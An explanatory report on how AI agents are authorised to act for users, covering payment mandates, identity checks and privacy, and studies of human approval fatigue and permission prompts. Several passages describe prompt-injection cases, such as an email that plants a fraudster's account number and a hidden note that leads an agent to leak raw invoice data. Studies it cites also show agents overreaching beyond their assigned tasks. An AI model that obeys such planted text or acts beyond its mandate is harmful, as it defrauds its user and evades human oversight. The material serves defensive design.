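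The record needn't expose everything about her. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* explains that no single participant sees the whole record. AP2 similarly has the agent reveal only the limits that a given purchase requires, so a concert ticket seller wouldn't learn which other sellers she had approved.

Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 and published the specification with an initial reference implementation. It planned to add the system to Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the following months. Google and Mastercard have since contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, as PYMNTS reported in *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. According to AP2's documentation, standardisation will continue in two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and the other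 on payments.

FIDO is a sensible choice because its members already maintain the passkey standards that a user could use to sign a mandate. A common standard would also spare merchants from supporting a different system for every agent. But it would not settle who pays for a bad purchase. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out, current protocols show technical authorisation but not legal responsibility.

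### What an agent can still do within its limits

The main objection to advance permission comes from the same white paper that recommends it. South writes that authorising flexible agents in advance is "at odds with least privilege", the security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. A user uses an agent partly because she doesn't know every step in advance, so she tends to allow more access than any one task will need. An injected instruction can then exploit any of that access.

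The household mandate allows the agent to pay up to $600 a month. The employee's December bills came to $310, which left $290 that an attacker could misuse. Because the mandate also limits payees and customer numbers, he could only make her overpay her own electricity, water and phone companies, and she could probably get the money back as credit. If she had listed "any utility company" without customer numbers, he could have had his own bills paid.

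Supporters reply first that she can narrow the mandate. A monthly total of $400 would reduce the spare amount to $90, but it would also lead to more interruptions. An electricity bill of $280 in a cold month would bring the total to $410, and the agent would have to ask her. No limit eliminates both the spare amount and the interruptions. Narrow limits work well for repetitive tasks such as bills, and less well when an agent has to work out the steps of an unfamiliar job.

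An attacker may also try to get the limits raised. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system for agents that requires biometric confirmation before anyone can increase a spending limit. The user must also review the first payment to any new recipient. Wang has written the software and aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones, but these figures are hypotheses still to be tested.

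A second reply concerns agents that pass work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires that no agent pass on more permission than it has. The Agent Authenticator similarly lets an agent hand over only some of its services and actions, and for no longer than its own mandate lasts. A second agent asked to read an electricity bill therefore could not pay it unless the first agent also passed on permission to pay.

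However, checking each step separately isn't enough to enforce a spending limit. If the employee's agent gave two helpers permission to spend $600 a month each, neither could spend more than the original mandate allowed, but together they could spend $1,200. The bank would have to count all payments under the original mandate against a single total. Her mandate avoids the problem by forbidding the agent to pass on its authority. Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents.

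These limits also work only if the service checks them. An agent that operates a website by clicking its buttons can look just like its user, as South notes, and the website may never check for a mandate. If the employee has given her agent her bank password, it can do anything she can do on the bank's site, regardless of the limits she signed. The agents that Axios found in customers' bank accounts often had this kind of access. Banks would need to give agents a separate way to access accounts before mandates could protect those customers.

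Supporters' last reply is that the user can revoke a mandate when something goes wrong. This is simple if every service checks with a central provider that the mandate is still valid. It is harder with tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting anyone, because a service that receives one may not be notified that the user has revoked the original. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard, lets providers notify one another of revocations, and the Agent Authenticator would destroy the agent's keys on receiving such a notice.

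Because a warning may arrive late, South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. An expiry date alone is a weak limit on an agent that can make hundreds of requests in a few seconds. The employee's mandate allows three payments a month, so a hijacked agent could make no more than that, however fast it worked. She could cancel the mandate as soon as she noticed an unexpected payment, but because nobody asks for her approval, she might not notice one until she checks her bank statement at the end of the month.

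## The case against identity checks: privacy and surveillance

With a mandate, an employee doesn't have to approve most of her agent's actions one by one, but supporters of mandates usually want a strong identity check before she signs one. Civil-liberties groups and data-protection authorities worry about more services being built around such checks. Every check she passes leaves information about her with someone else, even if no thief ever targets her.

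### How checks spread

The US Social Security number is a standard example of function creep, in which a system built for one purpose takes on others. The government introduced the number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. From 1946 to 1972, the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. Banks and landlords asked for the number anyway, and today it is an obvious choice for the government identifier that NIST requires in identity proofing.

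Identity checks are likely to become more frequent as they get cheaper. Suppose a document check costs an employer $2. Checking 10,000 employees every time they open a monthly payslip would cost $240,000 a year, so the employer would probably check them only when they change their bank account. If a wallet app makes the check free, the employer no longer has that reason to limit checks. Wallets could therefore lead to many more checks, even if each one reveals less about the employee.

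World's badge for Zoom calls could spread in a similar way. Companies can reserve it for sensitive calls, but one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). An employee would then show the badge in routine meetings too, and colleagues might become suspicious of anyone without one. Supporters of personhood credentials count on similar suspicion to encourage voluntary adoption, but a critic would say it makes a voluntary check compulsory.

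### A log of what people approved

Persona wants a record that links each of an agent's actions to an accountable sponsor. Over a few years, that record could become a detailed account of someone's life. Transaction binding would make the record more revealing, because each entry would contain the exact details of an action and a signature that the person can't easily disown.

The employer would know about the employee's salary change anyway, but she might use the same identity company to approve a payment to a clinic, a donation to a political group and a post under a pseudonym. The identity company could know about all of these, though no single recipient would. A thief might steal the company's records, or a court might order it to hand them over.

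New Design Congress, a research group critical of digital identity, argues in *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* that digital identity is central to the US programme of mass detention and deportation. It points to a searchable national citizenship database, unveiled in June 2025, that civil-liberties groups have called a surveillance nightmare. This evidence concerns government databases, not approvals for agents, but it supports the narrower point that people who hand over data under one government can't know what a later one will do with it.

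Some supporters of personhood credentials share the concern. Renée DiResta, who helped write the paper that proposed them, also co-wrote *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025). Larkin and DiResta credit the best systems with giving people secure access to public services, but write that other systems have raised serious concerns about surveillance, exclusion and data security.

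### Biometrics after a breach

In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, including passports and driver's licences. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

People can replace a stolen passport but not a stolen fingerprint. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, announced that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The Philippine privacy regulator cited the permanence of biometrics when it halted World's scans, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*. The regulator warned that one breach could leave a person vulnerable to identity fraud for life.

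This argument is strongest against IAL3, the highest of NIST's identity levels, because NIST requires the provider to keep a biometric sample. Keeping the sample longer gives the provider more time to use it to settle disputes about who enrolled, but it also gives a thief more time to steal it. The argument is weaker against IAL2, which people can reach without an automated face comparison. It hardly applies to passkeys, because the phone checks the fingerprint itself and never sends it to the service, so a thief with a copy of the employee's fingerprint would still need her phone.

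### Power over who counts as a person

A personhood credential can hide its holder's name from every service, but the issuer still has the power to decide who gets a credential. Adler and colleagues recognise this danger, which is one reason they want several issuers. Having several helps only if relying parties accept more than one of them. If the employee's payroll system accepts a single issuer and that issuer turns her away, she can't use a credential from another.

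*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), by the computer scientist Bryan Ford, argues that proof of personhood should be open to nearly everyone, regardless of nationality, wealth or connections. It should also give everyone an equal say and protect them from surveillance and coercion. A credential based on passports does poorly on openness. One based on iris scans can do better, but people have to trust whoever handles the scans.

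Molly White, a critic of cryptocurrency projects, discusses a trilemma of digital identity. Designers want people to control their own identities without a central authority, to keep their names private, and to be unable to create duplicate identities. Achieving any two of these goals is much easier than achieving all three. Government issuers and World prevent duplicates by putting an organisation in charge of enrolment, and critics distrust the power this gives the organisation.

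Humanize's *I Was Told the Internet Would Make Life Easier* (2024), a commentary from the conservative think tank Discovery Institute, objects that personhood credentials would add to the burden of passwords and security checks people already face.

Identity issuers can also withdraw from a country. Yoti stopped offering its Digital ID app in Spain on 10 September 2026 while it appealed a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users kept the app but lost updates (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Yoti said that staying would undermine its biometric security (Burt, 2026, *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*). From that day, an employer that accepted only Yoti would have had no way to enrol new Spanish staff.

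### Regulators and World's iris codes

World has scanned millions of irises, and data-protection authorities in many countries have challenged it. Several objected to how it obtained consent, because it gave people cryptocurrency for scans.

- **Kenya:** The Katiba Institute, a rights group, won a High Court judgment in May 2025 that barred World from collecting more biometric data. The court also ordered World to delete what it had, and Kenya's data-protection commissioner later confirmed the deletion, according to OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026).
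- **Philippines:** The regulator ordered a halt in September 2025. Torpey writes that it considered the payments "undue influence" that made users' consent invalid.
- **Thailand:** In November 2025, the regulator ordered World to delete 1.2 million scans, as Smalley (2025), in *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, reported. Opponents of the order planned to challenge it in court.
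- **Colombia:** The authorities ordered a permanent shutdown in October 2025, after nearly two million people had registered. They made the order final in July 2026, according to Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*.

An issuer could avoid much of the objection about consent by not paying people to enroll. World told Spain's regulator in January 2026 that it would try offering benefits such as digital subscriptions there instead of tokens, which would be a partial step. Its plan to put Orbs in employers' offices raises a different doubt about consent, because employees may find it hard to refuse a scan that their boss has arranged.

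Other authorities object to the scans themselves. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop collecting face and iris images, calling the collection "unnecessary and excessive". In Germany, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation, which then controlled the data, for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months. It ordered the foundation to erase the codes, obtain explicit consent for new ones and let people delete theirs. These orders take effect once the decision is final.

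The foundation replied that iris codes aren't personal data, because it stores them without names and nobody else has the cameras or software to produce a matching code. Tools for Humanity has since weakened part of this argument by publishing the Orb's hardware design for outsiders to audit. The foundation also said it voluntarily erased the old codes in May 2024, when it began splitting each code among several organisations.

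Suppose one number in the employee's iris code is 7. The software splits it by giving one organisation a random number, 52, and a second organisation 55. The two add up to 107, and the last two digits give back the 7. Neither organisation can learn anything from its own number. World's system uses more complicated arithmetic, which also lets the organisations compare a new code with the old ones without reassembling any code.

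Splitting the codes protects people only as long as the organisations holding the parts don't combine them. At first, these organisations included the foundation's own subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, and their contracts set a penalty for combining the parts. By December 2024, the outside holders included universities in Berkeley and Erlangen-Nuremberg, Damien Kieran of Tools for Humanity told Euronews (2024). That is an improvement, since independent universities have less reason to collude. The Bavarian authority nevertheless ordered the foundation to erase the parts as well as the whole codes.

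The dispute over deletion is harder to settle with better engineering. The foundation said that it already let users cancel their World ID and have their iris codes erased, despite a significant drawback, and that making the system depend on users' consent would defeat its purpose. The drawback is that someone suspended from a marketplace for cheating could delete their iris code, enrol again and return under a new pseudonym. To prevent this, a system that allows one credential per person has to keep a record of everyone who has enrolled, at least for a while. An issuer could keep iris codes for a few months after a deletion request, until the old credentials expire, but a suspended user could then enrol again and return.

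Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD (2026), examined World's newer design in February 2026. Tools for Humanity says that users now keep their own biometric data on their phones and that the system anonymises whatever leaves the Orb. The AEPD said the iris code still appears to be biometric data, because its purpose is to tell one person from everyone else. It also doubted that users fully control their data, since they can reach it only through the company's app. It wanted the company to consider non-biometric alternatives, and added that checking a biometric locally is often less intrusive than searching for one person among many. The AEPD issued a warning and did not find a violation, but World postponed its return to Spain, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

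A US judge has also rejected the idea that encryption ends a company's responsibility. On 30 September 2026, he ruled that encrypted faceprints from the iPhone's Photos app still count as Apple's under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and the lawsuit continues (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

### What cryptography can hide

Supporters of private credentials reply that most of these problems come from collecting too much data, and that better cryptography lets people prove one fact without revealing the rest. World released an open-source toolkit for such proofs in September 2026, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026).

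A simpler technique, selective disclosure, lets the holder of a credential show some of its fields and hide others. Suppose a state issues the employee a mobile driver's licence. It adds a different random value, called a salt, to each field and hashes the result. With made-up hashes, cut to four characters:

```
SHA-256(salt 1, full name)      =  a31f...
SHA-256(salt 2, date of birth)  =  07c8...
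SHA-256(salt 3, home address)   =  e95b...
```

The state signs the list of hashes. When the employee needs to prove only her name, her phone sends the name, the first salt, the list and the state's signature. The payroll system hashes the name with the salt, gets a31f, finds it on the list and checks the signature. None of this reveals her birthday. Without the salts, the system could find it by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century until one produced 07c8.

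The table compares what three parties could learn about the salary change, depending on which kind of evidence the employee used to approve it. It assumes that connections are encrypted and that the personhood credential uses a separate pseudonym at every service.

| Evidence | The payroll system learns | The issuer learns | An eavesdropper learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document check | The new account number and everything on her passport, perhaps with a new photo of her face | The passport office usually learns nothing, but a verification company may learn who she is, where she works and when it checked her | That her phone contacted the payroll system and the verification company |
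| Named wallet credential | The account number and every field in the credential | Nothing, unless the payroll system asks whether the credential is still valid | That her phone contacted the payroll system |
| Selective disclosure | The account number, her name, and a signature it can compare with other services' records | Nothing by itself, but it can recognise the signature if the payroll system shares it | That her phone contacted the payroll system |
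| Personhood credential | The account number and a pseudonym she uses only there | Nothing, even if the payroll system shares the pseudonym | That her phone contacted the payroll system |

Keeping an employee's passport out of the payroll system's files and preventing the issuer from learning where she works would protect her privacy. Hiding her name from the payroll system would achieve little, because it already has a record of whose salary it is changing.

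Selective disclosure doesn't stop services from comparing records. The user's phone sends the same hashes and signature every time, so a payroll system and a pharmacy could match their records of her even if she never told the pharmacy her name. The state could give her phone 30 single-use copies of the credential, each with new salts and a new signature. The two services would then have nothing to match, but the state could recognise any copy it had made, so it could still identify her by colluding with a service. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing that she has a valid signature without revealing it.

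Checking whether a credential is still valid can also reveal where its holder uses it. If a payroll system queries the state about an employee's driving licence at 10:05, the state learns that she was dealing with her employer's payroll system at that time. The state could instead publish a list with one bit for every licence, set to 1 if the licence is cancelled. A list for a million drivers is only 125 kilobytes, so the payroll system could download all of it and look up her entry privately. But her position on the list is a unique number that services could compare to link her activity, unless each copy of her licence has its own position.

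Checking the phone's security can also compromise privacy. A relying party may want evidence that the employee's private key is in secure hardware, so the phone sends a certificate from its manufacturer. A certificate unique to her phone would link all her visits, even if the credential hid her name. To hide each owner among many others, manufacturers can give the same certificate to a large batch of phones. The FIDO Alliance's rules for security keys call for batches of at least 100,000. However, a thief who extracts the key behind a shared certificate could make any device look genuine, and cancelling the certificate would affect everyone in the batch. When a service asks Google to confirm that an Android phone is unmodified, Google can also learn when the approval app was in use.

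Cryptography therefore removes much of the conflict over what services learn, if designers also deal with these side channels. It does not stop an employer from demanding a check for every payslip or an issuer from refusing to enrol someone.

### European wallets and mobile driving licences

The largest test of the private version of this technology is the EU's digital identity wallet, which holds documents such as identity cards and driving licences. EU law requires every member state to offer residents one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. By 2 December, a senior Latvian official thought that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification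 requirements.

The law addresses several of the critics' concerns. Using the wallet is voluntary. Services must register what data they intend to request, and they must accept pseudonyms when no law requires them to identify people. Issuers must not track how people use their credentials. The technical design protects privacy less than these rules require. In 2024, cryptographers including Anna Lysyanskaya and Jan Camenisch warned that the planned credentials relied on salted hashes and ordinary signatures, which would let an issuer and a service trace a user by working together. They recommended anonymous credentials instead.

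More than a dozen US states already issue mobile driver's licences, and the EU plans to offer its own version to all drivers by the end of 2030. The main international standard uses salted hashes, and the phone normally sends the data directly to whoever is checking the licence. But the standard also allows the checker to fetch the data from the issuer's server, so the issuer learns of each use. In June 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and dozens of other groups and experts signed the No Phone Home statement, which urged governments to rule out this kind of tracking in the design. They feared that officials could later switch on a tracking feature that had been left unused.

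Such groups have had limited influence on the technical work, which firms that sell identity checks can afford to join. In a 2024 discussion among developers of digital credentials, Adrian Gropper complained that their community had gone ahead without the two groups or the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Harrison (2024), who works for the people-search company Spokeo, replied that he had tried to involve civil-society organisations but understood that they couldn't afford to engage at such a technical level.

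### Who can reveal the name

If cryptography perfectly prevented anyone from tracing an approval to the employee, it would also prevent them from tracing a fraudulent approval to the thief. Suspending the thief's pseudonym wouldn't recover the money. The payroll system could require a $4,200 deposit from every anonymous approver to cover such losses, but few people who live on that amount each month could spare it.

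A compromise is to let a trusted party, such as a court, reveal the approver's name later. The approver's phone encrypts the name with that party's public key and attaches the result to the approval. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the encrypted name is the one in the approver's credential, so a thief can't attach somebody else's. The payroll system can't read the name, but if the salary goes missing, the employer takes its evidence to the court, which decrypts the name behind that one approval.

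The court's key could also decrypt the name behind every other approval. Anyone who stole the key, or had the power to demand it, would have the complete log that critics fear. Designers can reduce the risk by dividing the key among five organisations, so that at least three must agree to reveal a name. If each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least three fail is about 0.12%. But a new law could compel all five at once, and they might all run the same faulty software. Placing them in different countries would make it harder for one law to compel them all, but would also slow legitimate requests.

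No design gives both complete unlinkability to the approver and a reliable way for a victim to identify that approver. The choice should depend on the action. There is good reason to make identification impossible on an anonymous forum, but employees lose little privacy when a payroll system that already has their names records who approved an action.

### Limits, delays and reversals

Critics of identity checks would rather limit the harm mistakes can do, so that it matters less who approved them. For example, before paying an employee's salary into a new bank account, an employer could wait ten days and notify her through the phone number and postal address it already holds. She would have time to object, and the employer would need no new information about her. Email alone would be a poor choice, because payroll thieves have used mail rules to hide alerts.

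The employer could also limit the first payment. If it sent $100 to the new account on the next payday and the other $4,100 to the old one, a thief would get only $100. The employee would notice the missing money, and a fraudster would have little reason to try. These measures also help when the agent misreads the employee's request or an injected email supplies the wrong account number.

Delaying a payment is more dependable than trying to reverse it afterwards, because a thief can empty an account within hours. But a delay can also cause harm. An employee who has left an abusive partner may need to redirect her pay from their joint account immediately, and a letter to her old address would warn him. She would need a quicker route, and the employer would probably want to check her identity before offering it.

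The alternatives work best for money. A software registry can hold a new release for a day while others inspect it, but nobody can recall a medical file once an agent has sent it to a stranger. A service can still limit how many files an agent may send, or hold the first message to any new recipient. Critics have less to offer in place of asking a human first when even one mistake would be serious and permanent.

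## Do people decide when they are asked to approve?

Asking a human before an irreversible action helps only if the human considers the request. The right employee can approve the exact account number without reading it, even on a phone her agent can't control. Recording or hiding her name doesn't change whether she reads it.

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote the NIST post on agents and shared passwords, warn that agents which ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. They compare this approval fatigue to MFA bombing, in which a thief who has someone's password floods their phone with login prompts until they accept one. Agents' prompts may be harder to handle well, because unexpected login prompts are suspicious, whereas most of an agent's requests are legitimate and "allow" is usually the right answer. Fisher and Galluzzo add that thoughtless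 approvals undermine non-repudiation, which is a large part of the case for a named approver. The problem is likely to grow, since South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread.

### How developers answer permission prompts

Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask before they run a command or change a file. The AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 requested actions were harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

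Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

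Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Some of the decline may be due to differences among the testers, because people who click quickly answer more prompts. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look dependable.

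Developers' own accounts of how they review requests are more favorable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Research on phone permissions and browser warnings had found similar habits long before AI agents existed.

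Many users turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

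### When the approver is not a developer

An employee changing her salary account has more in common with the 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), none of whom worked in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks.

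Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model first, then the participant for anything it flags | 10.0 | 46% |
| The participant's standing rules, which can allow, forbid or ask | 10.9 | 67% |

The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, so participants should have refused most of the remaining prompts. They still approved almost half of those seven actions. People who wrote standing rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the agent then asked. Humans had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules.

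Fewer prompts therefore didn't lead to better decisions in this study, though 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. "Overreach" meant any action outside the assigned task, harmful or not. Among participants who decided every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted that. But 35% also let it delete the timesheet, which is harder to excuse. The comparison with standing rules is slightly weaker than a full experiment because Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group.

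People do worse when an attacker has turned the agent against them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic work, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. The study measured whether people noticed a problem while working, as an employee must when her agent has copied an account number from a fraudster's email.

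Human oversight can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight website tasks themselves and oversaw an agent on eight others. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load, according to Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

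### What bank transfer fraud shows

Bank transfers are a much larger test. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster deceives someone into sending money from their own account. The bank has already identified the customer, who logs in properly and approves the payment. In Europe, approval usually requires two factors and, for remote payments, dynamic linking to the amount and payee. This is close to the full version of named approval.

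The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Total credit transfer fraud also rose by 24%, to €2.5 billion, so losses from manipulated payers grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion.

Banks applied strong authentication to 77% of credit transfers by value, and those transfers had a higher fraud rate than the rest. This is probably because banks use strong authentication for larger and riskier payments, so the comparison doesn't show that it fails. Card payments with strong authentication had much less fraud than those without. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation requires new measures. According to the joint report,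 an authenticated payment can't automatically be assumed to be authorised.

In the UK, authorised push payment scams cost £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). They made up 45% of all payment fraud losses. The trade body divides them into two kinds, which moved in opposite directions:

- **Redirection:** The payer means to pay a genuine recipient but sends the money to a criminal's account. These scams fell from over half of the losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.
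- **False payees:** The payer sends money to the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fake seller, investment adviser or romantic partner. Losses rose by 35% in a year, to £437 million.

UK Finance says warnings and Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, may help catch redirection. They are less effective against false payees, because people who trust the recipient tend to go ahead despite warnings.

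The salary change resembles redirection, because the employee means to use her own account but the agent enters someone else's. Checking the name on the new account might therefore work better for a payroll system than asking her a second time, since the check wouldn't depend on her attention.

These figures count only the frauds that succeeded, so they can't show what fraction of deceptive requests an approver would miss. Many of the victims had also been persuaded by a fraudster, sometimes over months, whereas an agent's user may approve a request without reading it. The figures do show that a payer can approve a fraud even when strong authentication and transaction binding both work as intended.

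### How attention compares with identity

A simple formula helps to compare a stricter identity check with fewer requests:

harmful approvals = requests × harmful share × fraction missed

Suppose an employer has 100 employees whose agents each send 50 approval requests a day. Over 20 working days, that makes 100,000 requests. Assume that 0.3% are harmful, which is probably too high but keeps the numbers whole. If the employees are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, they miss 95% of the harmful requests:

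100,000 × 0.003 × 0.95 = 285

Suppose thieves who have taken over employees' accounts also make and approve 100 harmful requests, bringing the total to 385. The ratio of deceived approvers to other fraud is then close to the one for European credit transfers. A perfect identity check would stop the thieves' 100 requests but leave the other 285.

The employer could instead let software approve 95,000 harmless requests automatically. Employees would then see 5,000 requests, or two or three a day each, and the harmful share would rise to 6%. They would still receive all 300 harmful requests, so any benefit has to come from employees reviewing requests more carefully.

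| Approach | Fraction missed | Approved by employees | Approved by thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 requests | 95% | 285 | 100 | 385 |
| 100,000 requests and a perfect identity check | 95% | 285 | 0 | 285 |
| 5,000 requests, attention like Anthropic's testers early in a session | 83% | 249 | 100 | 349 |
| 5,000 requests, attention like Hossain's volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 55% | 165 | 100 | 265 |
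| 5,000 requests, attention like Hossain's volunteers with a summary of consequences | 24% | 72 | 100 | 172 |

Reducing the number of requests works better than a perfect identity check if employees miss fewer than about 62% of the harmful ones. Hossain's volunteers would meet that condition, but Anthropic's testers would miss too many even when fresh. The two groups did different tasks, so the table doesn't show what would happen at a real company.

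The software that screens requests will also make mistakes. If it approved 11% of the harmful requests, the share that Anthropic's automated check missed, 33 would go through without anyone seeing them. The total in the fourth row would rise from 265 to about 280, and most of the advantage over the identity check would disappear. If the approaches were combined, with a perfect identity check, a perfect filter and good summaries, only 72 harmful requests would succeed.

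### Clearer prompts

Clearer prompts have more direct evidence behind them than the other proposed remedies for inattention. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only" from a set of invoices. A note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The final request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and the agent is allowed to send email. To see the problem, the volunteer has to connect the file to the earlier copying.

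| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

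Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the summary did a further 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may have no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of several files, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each format.

These results probably overstate how well the prompts work, because half the requests were harmful, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. Clearer prompts also take time to read, so they are most practical when there are few of them. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts a day would take an employee almost half an hour, while two or three would take less than two minutes.

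Li and colleagues found that ordinary security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made the agent seem open about its risks. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. For the salary change, a useful prompt might state that all of the employee's pay will go to a new account whose number came from an email received this morning.

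### Fewer prompts

The evidence for asking less often is mixed. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports it, but Yan's results suggest that modest reductions may achieve little. Variable recurring payments, which customers authorise in advance within limits they set, work much like mandates. Open Banking (2026), a report on payments that British customers start through other companies' apps, found less fraud in these than in single payments. But people may use the two kinds of payment for different purposes, so the limits may not be the reason.

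Prompting people less often also means that something else must judge the actions they are no longer asked to approve. Anthropic's automated check did far better than people at recognising dangerous commands. In sessions the company had flagged for review, serious unrequested harm was less common with the check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), though users weren't randomly assigned to either method. A dangerous command is also easier to recognise than a fraudulent account number, which looks like any other number. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

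### Approving a whole plan

Another way to ask less often is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. Fisher and Galluzzo mention such "flight plans" as a possible remedy for fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic's figures don't show how often people catch a harmful plan.

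Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose the employee's agent proposes this plan:

1. Find the new bank's welcome message.
2. Copy the account number from it.
3. Replace the account in the payroll system.

She could read every word of the plan and sensibly approve it. The agent opens the fraudster's email and copies the wrong number only after she has approved. If separate software enforces the plan, it can stop the agent from taking an unplanned step, such as forwarding her payslips to a stranger. But the plan can't show her an account number the agent hasn't found yet, so she would still need to approve that number before the last step.

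People may want such checkpoints anyway. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work partway through a task to confirming it only at the end. A plan with one checkpoint before the sensitive action would fit that preference, but nobody has yet shown that it catches more fraud.

### Delays and second approvers

Most people would accept a cooling-off delay, at least in principle. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they were happy to accept slight delays to payments in return for security. The survey didn't cover waits of several days or measure how much fraud a delay prevents.

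The ten-day wait that critics of identity checks might prefer helps only if the employer's notice reaches the employee and shows the new account number. She would then see the number when she isn't trying to finish a task. Delays should do less against investment and romance scams, because victims can take years to recognise the scam.

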